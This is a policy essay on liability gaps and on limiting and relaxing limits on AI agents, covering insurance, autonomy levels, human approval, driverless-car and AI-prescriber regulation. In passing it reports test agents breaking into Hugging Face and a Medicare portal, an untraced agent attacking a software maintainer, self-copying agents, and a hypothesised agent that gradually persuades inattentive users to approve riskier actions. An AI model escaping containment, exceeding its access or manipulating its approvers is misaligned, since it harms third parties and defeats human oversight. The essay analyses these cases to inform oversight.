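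Nobody had to cut the power to the cold store, so the shutdown was not a tragic choice. It would have been closer to one if a power shortage had forced the port's agent to choose between the cold store and a nearby clinic. Even then, Danaher would want the owners compensated. He separates the problem of having nobody to blame from that of having nobody to pay for the damage, and suggests that social insurance funds compensate people when delegating to a machine causes serious harm that nobody anticipated. He also concedes that a company could dodge responsibility by calling an ordinary decision tragic, and wants open deliberation before anyone hands a tragic choice to a machine.

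So neither reply supports restricting an agent merely because nobody is to blame for what it does. Anyone arguing for restriction has to show that the agent does more harm than good, and that making somebody pay would not fix this.

### When an agent costs more than it earns

The earlier calculations covered whether the logistics firm would buy a $1m safeguard for its dispatch agent, but not whether the firm should run the agent at all.

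Suppose the agent earns the firm $1.2m a year after running costs, and nobody else gains from it. Without the safeguard, it has a 2% yearly chance of causing the $100m loss, so it costs society $2m a year in expected harm. With the safeguard, the chance falls to 0.5% and the yearly cost is $1.5m, made up of $1m for the safeguard and $0.5m in expected harm. Either way, the agent costs more than it earns, so society would be better off without it.

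If the firm has no insurance, though, an accident can cost it no more than its $40m in assets, so a 2% chance of an accident is an expected loss of $0.8m. It therefore runs the agent without the safeguard and expects to gain $0.4m a year. The owners of the goods expect to lose $1.2m a year that they will never recover, so society is $0.8m a year worse off.

The table shows how the result depends on what the agent earns.

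| Agent's yearly earnings | What the firm does | Yearly result for society | Best option for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6m | Doesn't run the agent | $0 | Not running it |
| $1.2m | Runs it without the safeguard | $0.8m loss | Not running it |
| $1.8m | Runs it without the safeguard | $0.2m loss | Running it with the safeguard, for a $0.3m gain |
| $2.5m | Runs it without the safeguard | $0.5m gain | Running it with the safeguard, for a $1m gain |

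The firm runs the agent whenever the agent earns more than $0.8m, but society gains on balance only if the agent earns more than $1.5m with the safeguard or $2m without it. An agent that earns between $0.8m and $1.5m should not be running. An agent that earns more than $1.5m is worth having, but the firm wrongly leaves out the safeguard.

Tougher liability can't correct this. Even if a court traced the agent immediately, held the firm strictly liable and awarded the full $100m, the firm would lose only $40m, and doubling the award wouldn't change that. Strict liability would stop the firm from running the agent only if the firm had more than $60m to lose.

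Under a negligence rule, even a rich firm may run an agent that does more harm than good. Shavell points out that a company that takes proper care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when deciding whether to carry on the activity. A firm with $500m would buy the safeguard, make $0.2m a year from the agent, and leave the owners with $0.5m a year in expected losses.

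A safety rule that required the safeguard would also be insufficient. The firm would pay $1m a year for the safeguard and face a 0.5% chance of losing $40m, so its expected cost would be $1.2m a year. The expected cost to society would be $1.5m. The firm would still run an agent that earned $1.4m a year, at an expected loss to society of $0.1m.

Required insurance works better, provided that the firm is strictly liable. If the law makes the firm carry $60m of insurance and the insurer can check for the safeguard, the cheapest way to run an agent is with the safeguard, which costs both the firm and society $1.5m. The firm then runs the agent that earns $1.8m and gives up the one that earns $1.2m, and no regulator has to find out what either earns. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same high premium with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard isn't worth buying. Running either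 agent then costs the firm $2m, so it gives up both.

A ban would also stop the $1.2m agent, but it would stop agents worth having as well. A rule that only companies with $100m in assets may run agents like this would do the same. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000, because accidents are unlikely. A company willing to pay $100,000 for the risk it creates should be able to run the plant, even if it doesn't have millions.

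Shavell's later model, from 2005, shows when a minimum level of assets is still worth requiring. Suppose the state can see how much money people have but not how careful they are or how much they gain, and that rich and poor gain equally on average. Excluding at least the poorest is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. For agents like the dispatch agent, with no care taken beyond the basic design, the average gain would have to be below $2m a year to meet that condition. But Shavell also found that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, so a minimum of $100m would be too high.

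That model assumes that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* studies cases in which care makes accidents smaller instead, and finds that a complete ban on people who couldn't pay for the harm can be the best policy. Such cases are difficult because a firm that can't pay for all the harm may gain nothing by reducing it. The logistics firm loses its $40m whether the agent spoils $100m of goods or $60m, so it has no reason to install an alarm that would limit the damage to $60m. Many precautions for agents, including spending limits and alarms that let a person step in, work by making accidents smaller.

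The case for restricting an agent is also stronger when it can harm people who have never dealt with the company using it. If a company can harm only its own customers, Shavell thinks asset and insurance requirements tend to do more harm than good, because customers who know about the danger will pay less or go elsewhere. An owner who hires the logistics firm can ask what its agent controls, but strangers can't protect themselves that way.

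### Proposals to restrict what agents can do

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would ban only fully autonomous agents. They divide AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At the next three levels, it chooses between set paths, then picks which tools to use and how, and then decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call full autonomy, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people have set.

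They draw the line there because that is where developers lose a means of control. At the first four levels, the developer decides which code the agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches the developer did not foresee, and may be able to override human control. Mitchell and colleagues examined how handing over more control affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. Greater autonomy can bring benefits, such as more help for users, but it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit that only full autonomy would bring.

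Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that humans should keep some control over any artificial general intelligence, in reply to those who hope a fully autonomous one could solve problems such as climate change and hunger.

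The paper's evidence comes from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. It supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy, but without accident rates it can't show how fast. Its definition of full autonomy is also hard to apply to coding agents, which write and run code as their ordinary work. Whether such an agent is fully autonomous depends on whether the limits around it hold. OpenAI thought its test environment would contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face, where all four of the paper's authors had worked in 2025.

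The ban would not have saved the goods in the cold store, because neither agent needed to write any code. The dispatch agent sent messages, and the port's agent used a command it already had. An agent at the fourth level can do $100m of damage if somebody connects it to the wrong switch.

Others want to slow the development of the most advanced models, whatever they are used for. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for this in September. A slowdown would not restrict agents already in use, but it could help victims indirectly. Courts would have more time to settle who is liable, and insurers could gather a few years of claims data on one generation of agents before the next replaced it.

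On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and each company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

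Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company that had reached the limit on text prediction could still use reinforcement learning to make its agents more capable.

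Whether a victim gets paid depends mostly on things that even a perfect measure of ability would leave out. The dispatch agent could be far below any limit on superhuman ability and still help to shut down a cold store, because the damage depends on the agents' permissions. The compensation depends on the firm's $50m in assets and insurance. Agreed limits on ability are better suited to disasters that no company could pay for, because prevention is the only protection against them.

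The Trump administration would leave these decisions to the companies. Trump has called warnings of AI catastrophe a hoax and rejected new federal rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that liability was the best guarantee of safety, and said in an October interview that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility". When asked about executives who want regulation, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." He also argued that the US must not lose its lead to China.

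This policy makes most sense for the companies Bessent was talking about. A developer with more than $100bn can pay for most accidents, so the threat of liability gives it a strong reason to prevent them, at least where the law would hold it liable. The policy is much weaker for the logistics firm, which faces an expected loss of $0.8m for $2m of expected harm. A developer that slows down alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so its executives have a reason to want a rule that binds everybody.

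### Benefits lost to a restriction

The calculation for the dispatch agent assumed that nothing goes wrong if the firm gives it up. But suppose the firm saves the $1.2m by not employing a human dispatcher, who would cause the same $100m loss in 1% of years. Giving up the agent would then reduce expected harm by $1m a year instead of $2m. Compared with the human dispatcher, the agent would leave society $0.2m a year better off without the safeguard and $0.7m better off with it, so a ban would be a mistake.

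Nobody has measured either of these percentages for human or AI dispatchers. A regulator considering a ban should therefore look for evidence about whoever or whatever would do the work instead. In Matthias's lung cancer example, the alternative to an imperfect machine may be no diagnosis.

Whether to scale back agents' capabilities also depends on how likely their accidents are to happen together. Human dispatchers in a hundred ports are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day, but a hundred copies of one agent might. Even if the expected harm were equal, the agents could be worse, because their losses would arrive together and could exhaust the money available to compensate victims.

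### Moving to foreign or open models

If one country restricts its own developers, deployers may turn to foreign models or to models anyone can download. Bessent claims that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but have no guardrails. He has a stake in the comparison, but a restriction that moved business to less safe models could backfire.

A limit could also leave victims with less money. Suppose the law makes a rich developer liable alongside the logistics firm, so the owners can recover the full $100m. If a limit on that developer's models leads the firm to switch to a free model whose publisher has no assets, the owners can collect only the firm's $50m.

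This is a strong objection to limits on what developers may build and a weaker one to limits on what agents may do in particular places. A port can refuse to let any agent cut power to a full store, whether the model behind it is American, Chinese or free to download, so the firm can't escape the limit by changing models. But limits on use do little against someone who runs a hacking agent from home, and the only chance to act against that danger may be when the model is released. For limits on release to work, developers in different countries would need to follow similar rules. Trump has said that he doesn't want an AI safety deal with China, although his administration plans to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents.

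### Gaps that a legislature can close by naming a payer

Some liability gaps exist only because the law has not settled who pays. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* lists four kinds of gap that AI can create: nobody is liable, the wrong party is liable, several parties are liable, or several legal regimes apply. In the last two, a party may escape liability because others are also involved. If a legislature can close any of these gaps by choosing a better defendant, the gap is not a reason to make agents less capable.

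In the activity example, naming a payer can remove the need for a ban. Suppose a developer with $10bn is strictly liable for whatever the firm can't pay. The developer expects to pay $1.2m a year if the firm has no safeguard and $0.3m if it has one, so it adds that amount to the agent's price. An insurer would charge the same for $60m of cover. Running the agent then costs the firm at least $1.5m, so it gives up the agent that earns only $1.2m.

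Any party newly made liable must have both enough money and some influence over the risk. Holding the nearest human operator liable would not meet these conditions. The technician on duty at the port, for example, couldn't pay $100m and may not have had time to stop the command. If no party has enough money, clarifying who is liable won't help, and the legislature has to choose between compulsory insurance, public compensation and limits on agents.

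### Insurers' retreat as an unplanned restriction

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that insurers are already restricting AI, though nobody decided that they should. It reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and calls this "regulating by withdrawal". In the past, insurers usually offered cover on conditions, such as compliance with a fire code, but with AI many are reserving the right not to cover it at all.

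Losing insurance can stop an industry. In 2012 the US and its European allies barred tankers carrying Iranian oil from getting liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload there, and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS argues that many businesses treat anything they can't insure as forbidden, and that customers often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers.

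But the tankers stopped because the ports required proof of insurance, and few laws or customers yet require companies to prove that their agents are insured. Without that requirement, insurers' withdrawal will mainly deter companies with plenty to lose. The logistics firm, with $40m, has little reason to buy full cover even when insurers offer it. A cautious company with $500m might give up a safe agent for lack of insurance while the logistics firm keeps using a dangerous one, which is close to the opposite of what society needs.

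CSIS recommends four remedies. The first is a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers the data they lack. Federal and state officials would also work on the exclusions before they become standard, and licensed organisations would check how companies control their AI. Finally, Congress would prepare a federal backstop for linked losses now and introduce it in stages. The independent checks matter most for the choice between cover and a ban, because an insurer that can confirm the safeguard can price cover for the $1.8m agent correctly, which lets the firm keep the agent.

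CSIS mainly worries that the US will adopt AI too slowly, and points out that China is expanding AI insurance to speed up adoption. That is a reason to make insurance available, but not to make it cheap. If a subsidy covered the firm's whole premium, the firm could again make money from an agent that costs society more than it earns.

### Four questions in order

A regulator can decide whether to limit a type of agent by imagining the worst harm it could plausibly do and asking four questions. Can somebody trace the harm to a person or organisation? Does the law make anyone liable for it? Can the liable party pay, counting its insurance? And can anyone undo the harm, either directly or by paying for a replacement?

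| Question with the answer no | Remedy to try first | When a limit is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Can somebody trace it? | Records and identifiers | The agent could do serious harm and its operator is unknown |
| Does the law charge anyone? | Strict liability or a no-fault fund | Rarely, unless nobody controls the agent |
| Can they pay? | Required cover or a richer payer | Nobody can secure the money, and the agent isn't clearly worth its risk |
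| Can the harm be reversed? | Safeguards and backups | The harm is grave or widespread, even if the defendant is rich |

Tracing agents to their operators comes first because a victim can't sue an unknown operator, however good the law is. Records and identifiers are usually much less of a burden than giving up the agent, so a limit should last only until they are in place. The limit should also be proportionate to the danger. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer had no known operator, which might justify requiring identification before an agent can publish articles about people, but would not justify forbidding agents to write.

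If investigators can trace the harm but the law holds nobody liable for it, the law should change and the agent can stay as it is. Weakening the dispatch agent because negligence law doesn't hold careful companies liable would give up the agent's benefits to avoid amending a statute. The exception is an agent without an owner, like the self-funding one that Leibo and colleagues imagine. A legislature could make the agent liable for its own debts, but it would have no owner to make it more careful, so there is a good case for stopping it.

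The economic case for limits is strongest when the liable party can't pay. Even then, regulators should try compulsory insurance before limits, because it stops the $1.2m agent but allows the $1.8m one. If no insurer will sell at a price the agent can earn back, the agent may do more harm than good, and the firm should stop using it or limit the damage it can do to an amount the firm can pay. But a refusal or a high price doesn't prove that an agent is harmful, because the insurer may lack data or may charge far more than the expected harm in case thousands of agents fail together. If there is good evidence that the agent's benefits exceed the risk, public insurance is better than a ban.

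The last question can justify a limit even when the answer to the other three is yes. $100m can replace spoiled food, but money can't bring back the dead or make leaked medical records private again, and nobody can recall an agent that has copied itself across the internet. Society accepts some irreversible harm, such as deaths from cars, so the possibility of one death isn't enough to rule out every agent. The case for a limit grows with the number of people at risk and the chance that nobody could stop the harm once it started. A test of hacking skills without safeguards is a good candidate for a limit, because an agent that escapes might reach a hospital instead of a software company, and compensation from OpenAI would not undo the harm to patients.

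In the cold-store case, investigators can trace the harm if both companies keep their logs. If both companies were careful, the law may hold nobody liable, which is a reason to adopt strict liability. The firm would then be $50m short, so it needs more cover. Money can replace the goods. None of this supports making AI models less capable, but until the cover is in place, there is a good reason to stop the port's agent from cutting power to a full store on its own.

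## Setting limits on agents and lifting them

A rule can stop the port's agent from cutting power to a full cold store on its own and still leave the agent free to do the rest of its work. Most useful limits are about this narrow. The table lists six things a company or regulator can limit.

| What to limit | Who can impose the limit | Harm it bounds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | The developer, or a government before release | Harm that needs a rare skill, such as hacking | Users retrain a downloadable model |
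| The agent's permissions | The deployer, or the owner of a connected system | Damage to systems the agent can change | Someone grants too much, or the agent finds a password |
| Its independence from human approval | The deployer, or a regulator | Actions a person would recognise as wrong | The person stops reading the requests |
| The number of copies | The deployer, or a developer that hosts the model | Losses that recur in every copy | One copy can do all the damage, or the operator opens more accounts |
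| The money it controls | The deployer or its bank | Bad purchases and payments | Some of the worst actions cost nothing |
| Where people use it | A regulator, or whoever owns the place | Harm particular to that place | The agent affects the place from outside |

An agent's permissions are usually the easiest thing to limit, because a deployer can change them without retraining the model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises companies to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs. It also recommends access controls over instructions. A model can fail to follow an instruction not to use a tool, but it can't use a tool that the surrounding software won't run. The framework is voluntary, though companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces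 New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how tight such controls can be. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month the human resources director signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details.

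A deployer can limit only its own agents, so the logistics firm can't change what the port's agent may switch off. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes isolating markets where agents trade with one another from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and having a person check outputs before they affect the real world. Someone could then have stepped in before the dispatch agent's messages led the port's agent to switch off the power. The proposal would also remove much of the time saving that led the two companies to connect their agents.

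### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The table applies these levels to the port's agent.

| Level | User's role | The port's agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A controller runs the power system and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The controller and the agent share the work, and the controller can take over any of it |
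| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and regularly asks for the controller's views |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something serious |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone, and the controller can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for the user. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision is highly autonomous but nearly harmless, while a level 4 agent with access to a power switch can ruin $100m of food.

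One proposal is for autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. In one suggested test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the testers add approvals, then advice, then more help until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

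The certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, so the developer has to renew it when any of these changes. This is sensible for an agent that works inside one company, but awkward at a port, where a new logistics firm's agent may connect every week. If each new agent counts as a change of surroundings, the certificate will keep going out of date. Otherwise, it doesn't cover the kind of exchange that shut down the cold store.

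Interface uses a similar scale to assign liability. Liability stays mostly with the user at levels 1 and 2, begins to shift to developers and integrators at levels 3 and 4, and falls more heavily on them at level 5, where the user has little control. The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars. It suits a passenger better than it suits the port, which has little control over each decision its agent makes but full control over which switches the agent can reach.

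### Whether human approval works

Every level below 5 depends on a person paying attention, and people tend to trust a system more after it has worked well for a while. IMDA calls this automation bias.

The best data on how people supervise agents come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of its coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That can work for code, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but it would not have worked for a command that cuts power to frozen food overnight.

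When Claude Code does ask, users approve 93% of its requests, according to another Anthropic post, *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). They therefore get little practice at refusing, though this doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because most of the requests may deserve approval. If the port's agent sent its controller 20 requests a day and one in 10,000 were dangerous, the controller would see a dangerous one about once every 500 days.

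IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean that nobody is reading the requests. Planting some dangerous requests and counting how many the controller stops would be a more direct check. In the earlier negligence example, human approval cost the port $50,000 a year, against an expected loss of $100,000. If the controller stops 12 of 20 planted requests, approval prevents about $60,000 of expected loss a year, slightly more than it costs. If the controller stops fewer than half, approval costs more than the loss it prevents.

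Having agents ask for approval less often can help. IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but requests permission before it edits them, runs commands or contacts the internet. It explains complicated commands in plain language, and asks again if a command the user has approved starts to look suspicious. IMDA also advises companies to refuse an action by default when no approver is available, which would leave the power on at the cold store.

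Feng and colleagues warn that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Rejection rates would not reveal this, since the user would be approving everything.

An approver may also take the blame for a system that nobody could have supervised properly. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They did not charge Uber, although it settled with members of the victim's family.

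The port's controller could be in the same position after approving the 10,000th request. The owners of the goods might be no worse off, since they could still sue the port. But the port could dismiss the controller and change nothing else, and the integrator could argue that a human decision caused the loss. An approval step that rarely works could therefore move liability away from a company with more money. A court should ask how many requests the controller had to read and how much time they had for each.

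### Matching exposure to cover

Some limits work even when nobody is watching. For example, a company can calculate the most its agents could spend before somebody stops them, and keep that sum within its insurance and other cover.

Suppose a company runs 400 purchasing agents. Each can spend $5,000 an hour, and the company takes ten hours to notice a fault and stop them. Each agent can therefore spend $50,000, and the worst spending loss is $20m. The company has $10m of cover, so it has to halve the number of agents, the hourly spending limit or the time it takes to stop them.

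| Change | Agents | Spending limit per hour | Hours to notice and stop | Worst spending loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | $5,000 | 10 | $20m |
| Halve the fleet | 200 | $5,000 | 10 | $10m |
| Halve the limit | 400 | $2,500 | 10 | $10m |
| Halve the time | 400 | $5,000 | 5 | $10m |

Halving the fleet gives up half the work, while halving the spending limit gives up much less if most purchases are small. Faster detection lets all the agents keep working as before, but it helps only if the limit is hourly. If an agent can spend its whole $50,000 in the first minute, the money could be gone long before the fifth hour.

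The company could also set one ceiling of $10m for the whole fleet and have its bank enforce it. Any agent could then make a large purchase on a day when the others were spending little. With either kind of limit, a fault that uses up the $10m leaves nothing for the next fault, so the agents should stop until the company has renewed its cover.

The rule assumes that all 400 agents fail together, which is reasonable for copies of one agent on one model. If each agent instead had an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, four would fail in an average year, at a cost of $200,000, and the rule would be far too cautious.

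A spending limit does not cap the damage an agent can do to other people's systems. The port's agent ruined $100m of goods without spending anything, and an agent can delete a customer's database for free. The size of such a loss depends on what the victim owned, which the company running the agent may not know.

A company can extend the rule to the systems an agent has permission to change by listing the worst possible loss in each. A port with $10m of cover could let its agent act on its own to cut power only to stores whose combined contents are worth less than $10m. Such a list won't help if an agent breaks into systems nobody gave it access to. OpenAI would not have listed Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, for example. To protect against such break-ins, a company has to isolate the agent, limit its hacking skills, or not run the test.

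### Driverless cars in California

California has more experience than most governments in limiting autonomous machines and then lifting the limits. Manufacturers of autonomous vehicles must prove to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that they can pay court judgments, through insurance, self-insurance or a surety bond. The rules adopted in April kept this requirement, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). The bond for testing was $5m in the 2024 text in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, and a 2024 bill on LegiScan gives the same sum for commercial use.

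The $5m requirement applies per manufacturer, whatever the size of its fleet. By September 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state. A flat $5m mostly keeps out companies that could pay almost no damages, whereas the exposure rule would require more cover as a fleet grows.

California issues permits for autonomous vehicles in stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a manufacturer tests first with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and only then applies for commercial use. The manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

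Until April 2026, the only formal penalties California's DMV could impose were suspending or revoking a permit, and it rarely did either. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how the DMV dealt with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In August 2023, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash. Halving a fleet should halve the number of accidents, but it doesn't make each accident less severe.

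The new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours, speed or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. The DMV used this power on 11 November, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. On 5 November three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incident involved no collision or injury, and suspended its freeway service in other states too.

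Waymo had already lifted one of its own limits too early. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May over incidents in construction zones, filed a recall in June describing more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed the rides later in the year. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

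Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, the ban could put some passengers in more danger by moving them into ordinary cars. But an average over all roads is weak evidence about the risk to road workers. The ban is narrow enough to address both concerns, because Waymo still carries passengers on city streets and tests on freeways with a trained person at the wheel, so it can collect the evidence it needs to get the ban lifted.

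### An AI prescriber in Utah

Utah has let an AI system prescribe drugs on terms that reduce physician oversight in stages. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews each decision after it is made, and after that checks a weekly sample.

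These numbers may be weaker evidence than they seem. If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. A hundred patients without an error are consistent with a rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. That may be good enough for an acne cream, where a mistake usually means a rash and a change of treatment, but not for a drug that kills one patient in 200 if wrongly prescribed to everyone who asks for it.

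The stages also depend on the number of patients. A better rule would loosen oversight after 100 patients only if the physician had found few enough errors, and tighten it again if the weekly samples got worse or the company changed the model.

### Permits, contracts and court orders

Most AI agents need no permit, so a regulator would often have to use some other legal instrument to limit them.

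| Instrument | Who decides | What somebody has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | A regulator | The company shows that its agent is safe enough | Costly for small companies with safe agents |
| Procurement rule | A large buyer | The supplier shows that it meets the buyer's terms | Affects only companies that want the contract |
| Insurer's condition | An insurer | The policyholder shows that its safeguards are in place | Misses companies without insurance |
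| Court order | A judge | The claimant shows that the law is probably on its side and that harm is likely | Usually comes after the harm has started |
| Moratorium | A legislature or regulator | Nobody shows anything about a particular agent | Stops safe uses along with dangerous ones |

A permit lets a regulator act quickly, because the company has already agreed to conditions and the regulator already has its data. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the first incident. No agency had comparable power over the agents at Hugging Face.

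Contracts can impose some of the same limits without a new law. The port could require every logistics firm's agent to submit its requests to the port's own software for checking. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD by default confines agents built into its suppliers' software to those products, because nobody has fully tested what they do across several platforms. An insurer can set similar conditions and change them at each renewal, but only for its own customers.

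Court orders are slower and less certain. The order against Perplexity's shopping agent lasted only from March to August. A moratorium, or temporary ban, needs no evidence about any particular agent, so it is useful when a new danger appears and nobody yet knows which agents pose it. It should have an end date or a test for lifting it, since otherwise a company with a safe agent has no way to get out from under the ban.

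A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company later called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

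There are reasons for a demanding test. Blocking a model stops every business that relies on it, and if blocking were easy, a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. But the developer holds most of the evidence about a model's dangers, and it is hard to prove that an accident is "imminent" when nobody has seen one like it before. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have met the test even while it was happening, because the damage was serious but not catastrophic.

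It would make more sense to require stronger evidence for broader limits. A regulator could suspend one risky permission for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion, as long as the company could appeal, but would have to go to court with much stronger evidence to block a whole model. If the bill's test applied to driverless cars, the DMV could not have barred Waymo from freeways, because cars entering a construction zone are not a catastrophe.

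### What to show before lifting a limit

A company that wants a limit lifted should show that it has dealt with the specific danger that led to the limit. Waymo's overall crash record doesn't show how its cars handle construction zones, which is what the DMV asked about. For the port's agent, the relevant test would be to simulate many variations of the message exchange that caused the shutdown, without putting any food at risk.

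It also needs enough real cases. Suppose a controller checks all 7,300 of the agent's power requests in a year and finds no errors. By the same calculation as for the Utah patients, this result is consistent with an average of up to three errors a year. The cases also have to be reasonably similar to future ones and reasonably independent of each other. A year without errors by one firm's dispatch agent is little evidence about another firm's agent, and ten copies of an agent that see the same messages don't provide ten times the evidence.

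The dispute over Cruise's account of its crash suggests that someone other than the company should check the evidence. The California DMV's December 2025 draft rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), allowed the department to consult outside experts on a safety case. They also required an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, another 25,000 test miles before a company could make certain changes to what its permit allowed. An agent likewise needs an updated safety case and more testing when its model or tools change, because its earlier record belongs to a different system.

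Finally, the company's cover has to grow with the exposure, and the company must be able to restore the limit quickly. IMDA describes a more gradual approach at Dayos, a software company that sorted its computer support requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

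Similarly, after a clean year, the port could let the agent cut power to empty stores on its own. With $10m of cover, it could then add stores holding up to $2m of goods, since five mistakes in a year would cost at most $10m. The limit can stay for a store with $100m of food in it, because the block costs $2,000 a year and there seems to be no good reason to cut the power there without asking anyone.
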